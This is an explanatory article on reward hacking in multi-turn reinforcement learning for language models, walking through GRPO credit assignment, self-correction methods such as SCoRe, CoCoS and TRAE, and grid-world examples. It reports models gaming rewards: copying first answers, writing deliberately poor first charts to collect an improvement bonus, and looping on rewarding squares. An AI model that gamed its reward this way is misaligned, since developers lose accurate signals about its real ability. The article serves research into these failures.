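# Reward hacking and reward misspecification in multi-turn reinforcement learning for language models

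## What does it mean to hack a reward over several turns?

Reward hacking is behaviour that a machine-learning system learns because it raises the reward in training, although it does not improve performance on the task the designers intended and may worsen it. It occurs in reinforcement learning, in which a system tries something, receives a number (the reward) for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high number. AI developers use reinforcement learning to make language models better at mathematics, programming and using tools. In the simplest arrangement, the model writes one answer and receives one reward. In multi-turn reinforcement learning, the model writes several pieces of text, with prompts, search results or a user's replies in between, and often receives a single reward for the whole exchange. The model can then raise its reward by doing worse in one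 part of the conversation to do better in another. For example, it may answer wrongly at first because correcting the answer later earns a high reward.

### One question, two answers

The smallest task in which this can happen has two turns. The model answers a question, is prompted to review its answer, and then answers again. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) gives an example in which n leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, and the model must find the remainder of (n+2)(n+4)(n+6). The model correctly reduced the product to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192, but wrote that 192 leaves a remainder of 1. It was then told that there might be an error and asked to rewrite its solution. On the second attempt, it replaced the 8 with its remainder, 1, and got 24, which leaves the correct remainder of 3. The model was never told that its first answer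 was wrong, so it had to work out for itself whether anything needed changing.

The language model in training is the *policy*, a rule that gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Each stretch of text it writes is a *turn*, and one complete run, here both answers with the prompt between them, is a *trajectory*. A *verifier*, used only in training, checks the answers, here against a known solution, and the result becomes a *scalar reward*, a single number. Developers usually subtract a *KL penalty* from this reward, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, typically a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning began. The penalty limits how far training can move the policy from the reference model, but it applies to useful changes as well as harmful ones.

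### From one number to a change in the model

The reward changes the model through the policy gradient. After a trajectory with a high reward, training makes every token that the model wrote in it somewhat more likely in the same context, and the higher the reward, the larger the push. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive the rule as

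$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, J is the average reward, τ is a trajectory and R(τ) is its reward. The term π(a | s) is the probability of a token given all the text before it, and the gradient of its logarithm is the direction to move the parameters to make that token more likely. The single number R(τ) multiplies the whole sum.

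Raw rewards make a noisy signal, because a reward of 1 means little on a question that the model always gets right. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, therefore samples several trajectories for the same question and scores each against the others. The result is the *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where μ is the mean reward of the group and σ its standard deviation. Suppose the model runs through the two-turn task four times, and the reward is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. The mean is then 0.5 and so is the standard deviation.

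| Trajectory | First answer | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | 1 | +1 |
| B | wrong | right | 1 | +1 |
| C | right | wrong | 0 | −1 |
| D | wrong | wrong | 0 | −1 |

If all four rewards had been equal, the formula would have given zero divided by zero. Implementations either add a small constant to σ or skip the group, and in both cases the model learns nothing from that question. So GRPO needs some *reward variance*, meaning rewards that differ among trajectories sampled from the same prompt.

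GRPO then applies the advantage to every token of the trajectory that the policy wrote, which excludes text from a search engine or another tool. *Self-Credit* (2026) describes the usual multi-turn version, with a right-or-wrong reward on the final answer and one advantage for all turns. In the table, the wrong first answer in trajectory B therefore gets the same advantage of +1 as the correction that followed it, while the correct first answer in C gets −1. Adding up the verifier's scores for both answers, as Kumar and colleagues do in their stated objective, would change the rewards to 2, 1, 1 and 0 and the advantages to about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. GRPO would then no longer reinforce the wrong first answer in B, but it would not reinforce the successful correction either.

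Shared credit does not directly teach models to answer wrongly, because the cases where it rewards a wrong first answer or penalises a right one average out over many samples. In the table, the pushes on right first answers (+1 and −1) cancel, and so do those on wrong ones. On average, training favours a right first answer by the amount it raises the expected reward. Suppose that, on a second look, the model corrects 40% of its wrong answers and changes 10% of its right ones to wrong ones. A right first answer then leads to a right final answer 90% of the time and a wrong one does so 40% of the time, so training still favours a right first answer by a margin of 0.5. If the model learns to correct 80% of its wrong answers, the margin shrinks to 0.1.

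In *Confident First, Reflective Second*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive this discount in general form and report a pattern that fits it. They trained a model that answers questions about videos, goes back to the footage, and answers again. When they rewarded only the outcome, final answers on the Video-MME benchmark went from 0.3 points less accurate than first answers to 0.5 points more accurate, while the accuracy of first answers barely changed, from 60.4% to 60.3%. These changes are small, but two other benchmarks showed similar ones. The reward gave less and less credit for a correct first answer, though it never favored a wrong one.

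The trajectories in a group share a question, but their second turns, the reviews, can start from different answers. The review in trajectory A started from a right answer and the one in D from a wrong answer, yet GRPO compares them as if both had started from the same point. *RTPO* (2026) makes this point about multi-turn training in general. A trajectory's advantage mixes a turn's contribution with the effects of the state left by earlier turns and of chance events afterwards.

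In longer tasks, a successful trajectory can include many bad turns. In *ProAS*, Ding, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They counted an action as unreasonable if it matched no valid step in a graph built from successful runs. By that count, 41.6% of the actions in successful ALFWorld trajectories and 39.6% of those in WebShop were unreasonable, yet training reinforced them. Such actions can also hurt later performance. In one ALFWorld case, the researchers inserted four unreasonable steps into the visible history of a clean run, without changing the actual state of the room, and let the model continue 50 times. Its success rate fell from 82% to 58%. That is a single case, and the 40% figures depend on how complete the graph was, since a sensible but new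 action would count as unreasonable until it was added to the graph. Even so, a large share of the credit appears to go to actions that didn't help.

### Four outcomes, two accuracies

Two attempts at one question have four possible outcomes, or *transition types*. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Rolling Stone Gathers No Moss*, write them as 1→1, 0→1, 1→0 and 0→0, where 1 is right and 0 is wrong. Lin and colleagues call 0→1 a "fix" and 1→0 a "break". *First-answer accuracy* is the share of questions with a right first answer (1→1 plus 1→0), and *final-answer accuracy* is the share with a right final answer (1→1 plus 0→1). Final-answer accuracy minus first-answer accuracy therefore equals the share of fixes minus the share of breaks.

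Kumar and colleagues measured these for Gemini 1.5 Flash on mathematics problems before it was trained to self-correct. The figures below are percentages of all problems, and those for 1→1 and 0→0 can be found by subtraction.

| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 36.8 | 15.8 | 52.6 |
| First answer wrong | 4.6 | 42.8 | 47.4 |
| Total | 41.4 | 58.6 | 100 |

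The model's accuracy fell by 11.2 points on its second attempt. Neither the final accuracy nor the difference between the two accuracies is enough to explain why. A difference of zero, for example, can come from a model that never changes its answers or from one that spoils as many correct answers as it repairs wrong ones. The repair rate also depends on the denominator. Kumar and colleagues report repairs as a share of all problems (4.6%), whereas Lin and colleagues report them as a share of wrong first answers, which would be 9.7% in this table. The model spoiled 30% of its correct first answers.

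### Reviewing and grading

The literature uses "self-evaluation" in two senses. Wang, Guo and colleagues use it for *reviewing*, in which the model looks at its earlier solution and then gives a final answer that replaces it. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, use it for *grading*. Their model answers an open-ended prompt and then, without changing the answer, appends five scores from 0 to 9, for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, to predict how another model will judge the answer. The reward has one part for the quality of the answer and another for the accuracy of the prediction.

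Reviewing and grading create different opportunities for hacking. A review can lead to a bad answer being corrected, so a reward may end up reinforcing bad answers that are easy to correct. A grade leaves the answer unchanged, but some answers can be easier to grade accurately than others, which gives a model rewarded for accurate grades some reason to prefer answers whose grade it can predict. A result about one job therefore doesn't necessarily apply to the other, even if two papers use the same word for both.

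### Misspecification, hacking and collapse

People often confuse three more terms. A reward is *misspecified* if it ranks some unwanted behaviour above the wanted one, so that a perfect learner would adopt the unwanted behaviour. This is a property of the reward itself and exists before any training. A policy is *reward hacking* when it has learned behaviour that raises the reward while progress towards the intended aim stalls or reverses. *Training collapse* is a lasting loss of ability or of variety in the model's output, and it can happen whether or not the reward rises.

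Published definitions mostly agree, but some are stricter than others. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call a reward misspecified if it fails to preserve the true objective's order of preference. This covers almost every practical reward, since hardly any gets every comparison right. For hacking, they cite a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues (2022), which requires the expected true reward to fall. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same work to define a hackable reward as one whose optimisation can lower the true reward. On the strict reading, the lack of improvement in first answers that Lin and colleagues observed is not a hack, because nothing got appreciably worse. On the looser reading it might be, if the designers wanted better first answers as well as better final ones.

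Reward hacking can result from a flaw in the environment as well as a flaw in the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of surprising behaviour by AI systems and separates flawed objectives from flawed environments. In one case with a flawed objective, an agent playing the video game Pokémon Red was rewarded for seeing new screens, which was meant to make it explore. It stayed in the starting town, where animated water and flowers produced new screens endlessly. In a game of hide-and-seek, the objective was fine but the environment was flawed, and the hiders won by pushing ramps through the wall of the simulated world, where the seekers could not use them. Conversations with tools also have environments, which can have similar flaws.

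For hacking to count as learned, training must also have caused or strengthened it. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore treats as its key question whether a failure is new or was already present as a weakness. In several of the settings tested, reward rose disproportionately on samples that an independent check rejected, so a rising reward curve would have looked like progress. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises developers to log the real measure of success separately from the training reward.

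Collapse causes the most confusion, partly because a hack can look like a collapse. Wang, Guo and colleagues write that a fixed reward "suffers from reward hacking", which leads to "model collapse". In their experiment, first-answer accuracy fell, which they attribute to a reward that was higher for a correction than for an answer that was right from the start. If so, the model learned the behavior the reward favored and may well have kept the ability to answer correctly. A model that has lost that ability needs a different remedy. Collapse can also occur without an exploit, for example when successes are so rare that most groups yield no signal and the policy deteriorates.

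### A pit worth 5 points and a pit worth 20

Behaviour alone does not show whether a reward is misspecified. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) demonstrates this in a world small enough to calculate completely. An agent starts in one corner of a five-by-five grid and is meant to reach the opposite corner, which gives a reward of +10. Each ordinary step gives −0.1, and two squares are pits that end the run. A pit normally gives −10, but Jueng changed this to +5 in one experiment and +20 in another, then trained agents with Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a table of how much future reward to expect from every move. In both experiments, all ten agents learned to walk into a pit.

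The causes were opposite. Rewards that come later count for less in this set-up, by a factor of 0.95 per step. The goal is eight steps away and the nearest pit four, so from the starting square they are worth

$$V_{\text{goal}} = 10\,(0.95)^7 - 0.1\,(1 + 0.95 + \dots + 0.95^6) \approx 6.38,$$

$$V_{\text{pit}} = R\,(0.95)^3 - 0.1\,(1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2),$$

where R is the reward for falling in. With R = 5 the pit is worth about 4.0, less than the goal. The reward as written still favoured the goal, and the agents missed it because the pit was closer and ended each run before they could discover anything better. With R = 20 the pit is worth 16.86, and the agents had found the best policy that the reward allowed. The balance tips at R = 7.774.

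Jueng reserves "reward hacking" for the +20 case and admits first misreading the +5 case as an example of it. A purely behavioural definition would include both, since in both the agent collects reward without ever reaching the goal. The label matters less than the remedy, which differs between the two cases. The +5 case calls for more exploration, whereas in the +20 case somebody has to change the reward, because better training would only make the agent choose the pit more reliably.

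Language models can get stuck in the same way. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models in text versions of older grid worlds, which have an observed reward and a hidden score for what the designers wanted. In a boat race, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over a single rewarding square instead of going round the track, and earned an average observed reward of 9.4. Qwen3-235B-Thinking drove proper laps and earned 24.1, with a far higher hidden score too. The loop was therefore a poor choice even by the observed reward, much like the pit worth 5. They then trained smaller models, of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the observed reward, and the gap between observed and hidden reward widened. They attribute this to a failure of exploration, because the models were competent enough to find a decent strategy at once and never found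 the safe one.

Ambiguity may explain some of that gap, because the prompts did not state the goal. When Qwen3-235B-Instruct was told to complete laps, its hidden score in the boat race rose from −9.1 to 22.0, still less than half of what the Thinking model scored without being told. Prompts to explore and a bonus for more varied actions did not solve the problem, which counts somewhat against the exploration account, though those interventions may have been too weak. In several of the worlds, the observed reward differs from the hidden one by design, so more exploration there could lead straight to the exploit.

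Nobody can compute the best possible policy for a language model the way Jueng did for the grid, but a much easier check is very useful for the two-turn task. It uses the reward for each of the four transition types and an estimate of how reliably the model can repair an error to work out whether starting with a wrong answer would ever earn more reward than starting with a right one.

### Many aims in one number

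Wang, Tian and colleagues propose the Proxy Compression Hypothesis to explain why rewards go wrong so often. What people want from a model depends on many features, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, but training needs a single score. Reducing these features to one score loses information, so quite different behaviours end up with the same reward. Optimisation then pushes the policy towards whichever of those behaviours is easiest to produce. The third factor in the hypothesis is that the model and its evaluator adapt to each other and develop shared blind spots.

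The two-turn task illustrates the first part of this. A reward for the final answer gives the same score to a correct answer that stays correct (1→1) and a wrong answer that gets corrected (0→1), so the difference between them is lost before training starts. Adding several rewards together loses information in a similar way. However, a fixed answer checker cannot adapt to anyone, so the third force is absent in that setting and any reward hacking must come from the other two.

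The hypothesis is plausible, but it may explain too much, because every scalar reward compresses something, including the many that cause no trouble. To be testable, it has to predict where hacking will appear and what will remove it. For example, it predicts that a model with separate scores for its two answers should stop trading one for the other. Lin and colleagues give a reason to expect only partial success. Both answers come from the same parameters, so an update that improves the review can still disturb the first answer, even if credit is divided cleanly between them. The pit worth 5 points is harder for the hypothesis to explain, because all ten agents went into the pit even though the single reward ranked the goal above it.

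## Why do models rewarded for correct answers often fail to learn to correct themselves?

Suppose that the two-turn task gives a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model can get the reward by finding and fixing the mistakes in its first answer, or by giving the best first answer it can and then repeating it. Only the first policy corrects itself, but the reward doesn't favour it, because both policies get 1 when their final answer is right.

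In 2024, Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed an explanation for this failure, which they had seen in their own training runs. They argue that on the training questions, a model can do equally well by learning to correct its first answer or by learning to get the first answer right and repeat it. On new questions the first answer is wrong more often, and a model that has only learned to repeat itself cannot recover. They compare this to a known problem in meta-learning, where a system practises on many small tasks, each with a few worked examples, so that it can later learn new tasks from examples alone. If the system can memorise the answers to its practice tasks, it never learns to use the examples. In self-correction, the earlier attempt plays the role of the examples, and the model learns not to use it.

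### Copying pays from the start

The tie is exact only if the model can learn to answer every training question correctly at the first try. Long before that point, copying tends to earn more than reviewing. Let p be first-answer accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that a review fixes, and b the share of right answers that it breaks. Reviewing beats copying only if

$$(1-p)\,f > p\,b.$$

For Gemini 1.5 Flash before training, p was 0.526, f about 0.097 and b about 0.30, so the left side is 0.046 and the right side is 0.158. The model could gain 11.2 points of final accuracy by never changing its answers, which is probably much easier to learn than finding errors. The condition gets harder to meet as first answers improve. At a first-answer accuracy of 90%, f must be more than nine times b.

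Kumar and colleagues first tried ordinary multi-turn reinforcement learning that rewarded only the second attempt. They expected the gap between first-attempt and second-attempt accuracy to widen, since the objective did not train the first attempt directly. Accuracy rose on both attempts, but the gap did not widen, and the model soon gave the same answer twice on most questions. The same parameters produce both attempts, so training that improved the second answer also improved the first.

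### Examples of corrections are not enough

The obvious alternative is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate examples of good corrections. Kumar and colleagues built such examples from Gemini 1.5 Flash's own output on MATH, a benchmark of competition math problems. One method, STaR, kept only the conversations in which the model had turned a wrong answer into a right one. The other, Pair-SFT, paired wrong answers with correct answers to the same problem. They also tried adding conversations in which both answers were right. The figures are percentages of all test problems.

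| Fine-tuning data | First answer right | Final answer right | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR, plus right answers kept | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT, plus right answers kept | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |

A model trained only on successful corrections kept changing right answers to wrong ones, because none of its examples showed when to leave an answer alone. Adding examples of right answers left unchanged to the Pair-SFT training data produced a model that never changed a wrong answer to a right one, or a right answer to a wrong one. The best of the four models gained 1.8 points from its second attempt.

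Pair-SFT also suffered from distribution shift, a mismatch between the data a model is trained on and the inputs it later receives. During training, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of first answers from the original model, but worse at correcting its own new answers. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the model trains on its own current mistakes, but the runs with an ordinary reward showed that the model can still learn to copy its first answer.

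### SCoRe's two stages

Kumar and colleagues propose SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning) as a remedy. It trains the model in two stages, first to make its revised answer depend less on its initial one, and then to improve both answers.

Stage I rewards only the second answer, and a strong KL penalty holds the first answer close to what the base model would have written:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_2 - \beta_2\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{first answer})\,\big].$$

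Here r₂ is 1 if the second answer is right and 0 otherwise. The weight β₂ was 0.1 for mathematics and 0.25 for code, while a much weaker penalty, with a weight of 0.01, applied to both turns. The β₂ penalty blocks the model from raising its reward by improving its first answer, which would normally be welcome. The model therefore has to get its gains from the review and practise on first answers that are often wrong.

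Stage II lifts the strong penalty and rewards both answers. To keep the model from sliding back into copying, it adds a *progress bonus* to the reward for the second answer:

$$r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1), \qquad \alpha = 10.$$

| Transition | Correctness reward | Bonus | Total for second turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1→1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0→1 | 1 | +10 | 11 |
| 1→0 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| 0→0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

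The bonus increases the incentive for a right second answer equally whether the first answer was right or wrong, even though it looks like a reward for corrections. The total reward is 11r₂ − 10r₁, and r₁ is already settled when the review starts. After a right first answer, the total is 1 if the second answer is right and −10 if it is wrong. After a wrong first answer, the total is 11 or 0. A right second answer therefore earns 11 more than a wrong one in both cases, compared with 1 more without the bonus. The bonus makes the second turn count eleven times as much relative to the first turn and the KL penalty, but doesn't change which second answer is best.

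That holds because SCoRe credits each turn only with its own reward. If the first turn shared in the bonus, the model could earn more reward by getting its first answer wrong. When Kumar and colleagues passed 80% of the later reward back to the first turn, the model went back to copying. They had also cut the bonus to a tenth (α = 1), so it is unclear which change was responsible.

### What SCoRe gained

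On 500 held-out MATH problems, the SCoRe model's accuracy rose from 60.0% on its first answer to 64.4% on its second. The base model lost 11.2 points between attempts, so SCoRe's gain of 4.4 points was a 15.6-point improvement. Most of that improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, which happened on 1.4% of problems, down from 15.8% for the base model. The share of problems where the model corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. SCoRe had fewer wrong first answers to correct, however, and the fraction of those it corrected rose from about 10% to 14.5%. A model that simply repeated its first answer would never have made a right answer wrong, so SCoRe's net gain over copying was 22 problems, with 29 corrected and 7 made wrong.

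Kumar and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time.

| Training | First answer | Final answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | +4.4 |
| Without Stage I | 59.2 | 61.4 | +2.2 |
| Without the progress bonus | 60.0 | 62.6 | +2.6 |
| STaR in place of Stage II's reinforcement learning | 56.2 | 58.4 | +2.2 |
| Single-turn training | 61.8 | 59.4 | −2.4 |

Each part of SCoRe seems to contribute about 2 points, or roughly ten of the 500 problems, so the ranking of the parts is uncertain. The single-turn result is more informative. A model trained only to answer once gave the best first answers but made them worse on review. Its first answers scored 61.8%, only 2.6 points below what SCoRe reached with two attempts.

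Whether the extra attempt is worthwhile depends on how else the computing time could be used. With a budget of 32 solutions per problem, sampling all 32 independently and taking the most common answer raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while sampling 16 and having the model revise each one once raised it by 10.5.

The results for code were stronger. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, a Gemini 1.0 Pro model trained with SCoRe improved from 52.4% on its first attempt to 64.6% on its second, while the base model improved from 53.7% to 56.7%. Pair-SFT nearly matched SCoRe at repairing another model's faulty programs (59.8% against 60.6%), but its accuracy fell by 1.8 points when it revised its own. SCoRe has since become a standard point of comparison, and *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) re-implements it as a trained baseline with the same bonus of α = 10.

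### Models that rarely change their answers

Stage I assumes that training can change the second answer while keeping the first one fixed. Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, found that this assumption failed for Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters. The penalty on the first answer grew uncontrollably, and the reward fell to zero.

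The researchers suspected that Stage I collapsed because the model's two answers were too alike. When its second answer was wrong, it was a near-copy of the first in 93% of cases, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Any update that changed the second answer therefore also changed the first, which the penalty discouraged. To test this, they fine-tuned a version of the model on pairs of Qwen's first answers and Gemini's second answers, so that it learned to write a different second answer. Stage I no longer collapsed, even with β₂ at 0.25. Removing the penalty also prevented the collapse. These two checks make the explanation fairly convincing, at least for this model.

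Their own method, CoCoS, drops the strong penalty and gives the whole conversation one reward:

$$R = (r_2 - r_1) + \gamma\, r_1.$$

Each r is now the share of unit tests the program passes, so partial progress counts. With γ = 1, the first score cancels out, so only the second answer affects the reward, and the model again failed to learn self-correction. With γ = 0, only improvement is rewarded, and the model learned to lower its first score. Cho and colleagues settled on γ = 0.5. This still gives a higher reward for a correction (1) than for an answer that was right from the start (0.5), although their results show no visible decline in first answers.

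On MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, the CoCoS model scored 45.0% on its first answer and 54.2% on its second, fixing 11.0% of all problems and breaking 1.8%. Comparing it with the starting model, which scored 9.0% and 10.2%, exaggerates the gain, because the original Qwen model scored 43.8% and 44.6% when its prompt included three worked examples. Training mostly restored the first-answer accuracy that the model already had with a better prompt, but the improvement from first to second answer was new. Part of that improvement came from rewarding the share of tests passed, since an all-or-nothing reward led to the same first-answer accuracy but only 51.2% on the second.

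A larger improvement from the first answer to the second doesn't always mean a better model, though. With DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, Cho and colleagues also trained a version that learned only from its second turn. It scored 36.4% on the first answer and 55.4% on the second, a gain of 19.0 points. CoCoS gained 12.2 points, from 48.2% to 60.4%, but scored higher on both answers.

A model also needs enough skill in the subject for its revisions to succeed. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applied GRPO to models that reasoned poorly in Korean, then tested them on mathematics problems presented with wrong solutions. The training had not taught the models to correct those solutions.

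### Giving each review its own credit

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ReCoder*, found the same copying problem in a task with much richer feedback. Their model writes code to reproduce a picture of a chart, sees either the chart its code produced or an error message, and then revises the code. When trained using GRPO on whole trajectories with a reward for the final chart, the model repeated its code unchanged in 46.9% of cases and improved only 3.4% of charts. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the starting model's weakness at revision. Once a program runs, rewriting it lowers the expected score, so training encourages the model to leave it alone. The inequality above applies here too, so the model has an incentive to copy even when it can see its own output.

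Their remedy changes which attempts GRPO compares. For each chart, the model writes one first program and then a group of revisions that all start from it. Only the revisions are used in the update, so a revision gets a high advantage only if it beats other revisions of the same code. After this stage, the model repeated its code in 16.8% of cases and improved 14.4% of charts. A second stage trained both turns together. After that stage, the average score for matching the original chart's elements rose from 83.7 on the first attempt to 86.0 on the second. A variant trained on whole trajectories, with some reward for the first chart and for improvement, reused its code in 55.6% of cases and still scored 85.5.

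*Escaping the Echo Trap* (Du, Xue and colleagues, 2026) extends the diagnosis to conversations with several rounds of review. Qwen3-8B-Base starts from an answer prepared in advance and revises it three times. After ordinary fine-tuning or GRPO, it typically made useful changes in the first round and then repeated itself. Du and colleagues call this the echo trap and give two causes. One is that the first round removes the easy errors, leaving ones that take many tries to fix. The other is that all rounds receive the same advantage value, so if the first round fixes the answer and the next two copy it, training reinforces the copying as strongly as the fix.

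Their method, TRAE, lets the conversation branch. The model writes two different revisions at each step, which makes two after the first round, four after the second and eight after the third. A revision v at round t then receives credit for its own correctness and for what followed from it:

$$r_v = r_v^{\text{own}} + \sum_{k=t+1}^{3} \gamma^{\,k-t}\,\hat r_k, \qquad \gamma = 0.5,$$

where r̂ₖ is the average correctness of its descendants in round k. If a first revision is wrong and everything after it is right, it gets 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. A first revision that is right gets at least 1, unless later answers break the required format. The order would flip at γ = 1, where the wrong one could earn 2 and the right one only 1, and in Du and colleagues' tests that setting did worse.

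Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the base model's accuracy fell from 36.1% to 24.2% after three rounds of review. The GRPO model started at 42.8%, rose to 45.8% after one round and returned to 42.8% after three. TRAE rose from 46.7% to 56.2%. Of that 9.5-point gain, 8.1 points came in the first round and none in the third, so the model mostly learned to improve its answers in one review without making them worse later. On Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, the gain on MATH-500 was only 1.6 points.

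The experiments give less support to the tree itself. TRAE also rewards each answer for being correct, which trajectory-level GRPO does not. On MATH-500, GRPO reached 69.8% after three reviews. TRAE reached 79.0% when each revision got credit only for its own correctness, and 82.4% when it also got credit for its descendants, so most of the advantage came without credit for later rounds. TRAE also compares all revisions from the same round, even if they started from different answers. Tang and colleagues avoid this problem by using a shared first draft, but TRAE still has it after the first round.

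### Does it help to say "try again"?

In this work on self-correction, only Tang and colleagues tell the model whether its first answer was wrong, using error messages. Chung, Du and Fu (2025), in *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning*, point out that without such feedback, SCoRe's model has a strong incentive to copy its first answer. In their set-up, a correct answer ends the conversation. After a wrong one, they tell the model it was wrong and let it try again, up to a limit of between one and five attempts. Repeating a wrong answer is then certain to fail, so copying it no longer earns the same reward as correcting it.

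When allowed a second attempt at test time, a copy of Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B trained with multiple attempts improved from 45.6% to 52.5% across five mathematics benchmarks. A copy trained on single answers improved from 42.3% to 43.2%. Multi-attempt training also seemed to improve the first answer slightly (an average of 45.4% against 43.5% in a separate table), but the higher average came from gains on two small competition sets. The single-answer model did better on the larger MATH-500 and OlympiadBench.

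Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, used nearly the same design with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Their reward shrinks with each extra turn, and they penalize repeated answers. After single-turn training, the model gave the same answer five times in about 70% of the cases it failed. With their method, success within five turns on the mathematics problems rose from 79.7% to 88.5%. Training on HotPotQA, a set of factual questions, gave a smaller gain of 5.9 points on that set and slightly lowered the score on a set of theorem questions.

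A few months later, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) reported the opposite in *Multi-Turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*. They trained the same Qwen model with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Models trained on single turns did as well as those trained on multiple turns when tested with eight turns and feedback after each wrong answer, and the multi-turn models did worse when tested with eight independent attempts. The drop was smaller when the reward shrank with the number of turns.

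They also criticise the earlier comparison. Liu, Wang and colleagues gave their own model five sequential attempts with feedback, while the single-turn model made five independent attempts without any. Feedback rules out wrong answers and leaves fewer to choose from, so the two scores measure different things. This is a serious objection, especially for multiple choice. On MMLU, whose questions have four options, Liu, Wang and colleagues report 85.2% within five turns, but a model that guessed at random without repeating an answer would reach 100% within four. The objection doesn't apply to Chung and colleagues, who gave both of their models the same further attempts.

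The negative result also has a measurement problem. Liu, Song and colleagues evaluated at temperature 0, where a model always chooses its most probable next token. Eight independent attempts would then be nearly identical, and the score would amount to first-answer accuracy. If so, their single-turn model gained almost nothing from seven more tries, which fits the repetition that Liu, Wang and colleagues saw. The multi-turn models started lower and caught up, so they had learned to use the feedback, but only enough to make up for worse first answers.

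The studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Training with feedback probably does teach a model to respond to it. Whether this raises final accuracy depends on how many errors remain after good single-turn training, and fewer remain on grade-school problems than on competition mathematics. The algorithms also differ (PPO in both positive studies, GRPO in the negative one), and no study has varied difficulty and algorithm separately. Unlike SCoRe's model, a model that has learned to respond to "that is wrong" still depends on someone knowing that its answer is wrong.

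### A tie, and what it takes to break it

When models learn to copy their first answer instead of correcting it, the problem is mostly an underdetermined objective. A reward for the final answer ranks copying and correcting equally when they reach the same answer, so training settles on whichever is easier to learn. The usual sign of hacking is also missing, since the accuracy of both answers rose in Kumar and colleagues' standard runs. Somebody who only wanted correct final answers would have little to complain about. The case for calling it hacking is stronger if the developers wanted the skill of self-correction itself, because then the reward rose without progress toward their goal.

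The tie also hides an exploration problem, like that of the grid-world agents that fell into the pit worth 5 points before they could find the goal. A model that reviews badly loses reward whenever it tries, so it stops trying before it can improve. This explains why several successful remedies first gave the model practice at reviewing, through SCoRe's Stage I or Tang and colleagues' shared first draft. Changing the reward to favour corrections is more direct but riskier, because it replaces a tie with a preference. When Tang and colleagues added a small bonus for improvement to their whole-trajectory reward, the model learned to write extremely poor first charts, and so improved 87.5% of them on the second attempt.

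## Why can a reward for corrections teach a model to answer wrongly first?

In Tang and colleagues' experiment, the extremely poor first charts resulted from adding a small bonus for improvement to the reward. The model earned the score of its final chart, at most 1, plus 0.1 if that chart scored higher than the first. The first chart's score earned nothing. Without the bonus, 91.8% of the programs for drawing the first charts ran, and the average score for matching the original chart's elements was 81.8. With the bonus, 64.5% ran and the average score was 66.7. The second charts' average score hardly changed (83.9 without the bonus, 84.3 with it), so the model could still draw good charts but did worse on its first attempt.

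Training can make wrong first answers more common if conversations that begin with them earn more reward on average, even if the model has no plan to deceive. Whether they earn more depends on the reward for each transition type and on how reliable the review is.

### What a wrong start is worth

Let h be the chance that the review keeps a right answer, and c the chance that it fixes a wrong one. If R is the total reward for a conversation, the two possible starts are worth

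$$V_{\text{right}} = h\,R(1\to1) + (1-h)\,R(1\to0),$$

$$V_{\text{wrong}} = c\,R(0\to1) + (1-c)\,R(0\to0).$$

When one reward covers the whole conversation, training favours a wrong first answer if the second value is larger. Suppose that h is 0.95 and c is 0.9, that a right answer kept earns 1, and that any wrong final answer earns −1. To encourage reviewing, the developers pay 1.5 for a correction. A right start is then worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, and a wrong start is worth 1.35 − 0.10 = 1.25. With these penalties, the two are equal when

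$$R(0\to1) = \frac{2h}{c} - 1 \approx 1.11,$$

so paying 12% more for a correction than for an answer that was right all along is already too much.

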